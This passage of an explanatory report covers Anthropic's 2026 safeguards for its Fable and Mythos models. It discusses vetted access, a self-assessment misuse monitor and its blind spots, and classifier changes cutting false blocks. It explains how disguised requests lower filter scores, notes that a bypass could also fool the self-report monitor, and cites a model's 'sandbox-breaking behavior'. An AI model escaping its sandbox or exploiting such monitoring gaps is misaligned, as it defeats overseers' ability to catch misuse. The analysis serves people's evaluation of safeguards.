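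Vetted users don't need to bypass the filters, so protection depends on how well Anthropic checks applicants, how well those users guard their accounts, and whether anyone notices misuse. The company also offers Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Enterprise customers can use it there without joining the verification programme. They get the model's help with one defensive job, and the product limits what else they can ask for.

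Anthropic now has the model review its own conversations for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's answers. The model then briefly assesses whether the conversation involved a harmful request, what kind of harm it was, and how urgently a person should look at it. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

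A false alarm here leads only to some extra review. Zhang and colleagues say the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that others missed. But its success rate is measured against another classifier, so misuse that both miss doesn't count as a failure. A bypass that gets the model to treat a request as harmless might also get it to report the conversation as harmless.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Since July Anthropic has mostly been loosening Fable's filters. All the effects in the table are its own figures.

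| Date (2026) | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | New classifier for the technique in the Amazon report | Blocks it in over 99% of cases, with more false alarms in routine coding |
| Early August | Narrower biology rules, with fallback to the newer Opus 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, which may look for vulnerabilities but not write exploits | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool |
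| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than 5.1, with cybersecurity down 60% and biology down 40% |

Cybersecurity blocks would now be at about 16% of their August level if the September and November cuts applied to the same users, but this is only a rough guide because the cuts cover different sets of products. Part of the September drop also came from Anthropic's decision to permit a kind of work it used to block, which reduces blocks without making the filter any better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

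The August change was more clearly meant to make the classifier more accurate. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define forbidden and permitted biology, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 became more usable for health questions and for clinicians. Requests about virology, toxicology and drug design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic still advised professional biologists not to rely on Fable.

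Fewer blocks could mean a smaller safety margin. In the earlier example, if the filter blocked from 55 instead of 40, the same 20-point disguise would let through a dangerous request with a true score of 74. A more accurate classifier could avoid this if disguises lowered its scores less. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as 5.1's, and outside testers could check this by running the same attacks on both.

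Its description of the test results has also changed. In June it said that nobody had found a universal bypass. In September, after tests by outside organisations, it said it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" universal bypass for either Fable 5.1 or Fable 5. Critical is the top level of the severity scale, so the September statement would still be true if someone had found a high-severity one.

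Later releases keep the same basic arrangement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September release describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, and thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November pair also differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic has also extended fallback to less powerful models. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can now pass requests for exploits or break-in tests to Opus 4.8.

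The filter still diverts some defensive work. Le Goff, in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, cites an independent evaluation in which Fable 5.2 handed Opus 4.8 a request for a plan to make an application more secure. He adds that the 55% reduction in false positives comes from Anthropic's own trials and doesn't predict how likely the filter is to divert a particular user's next request.
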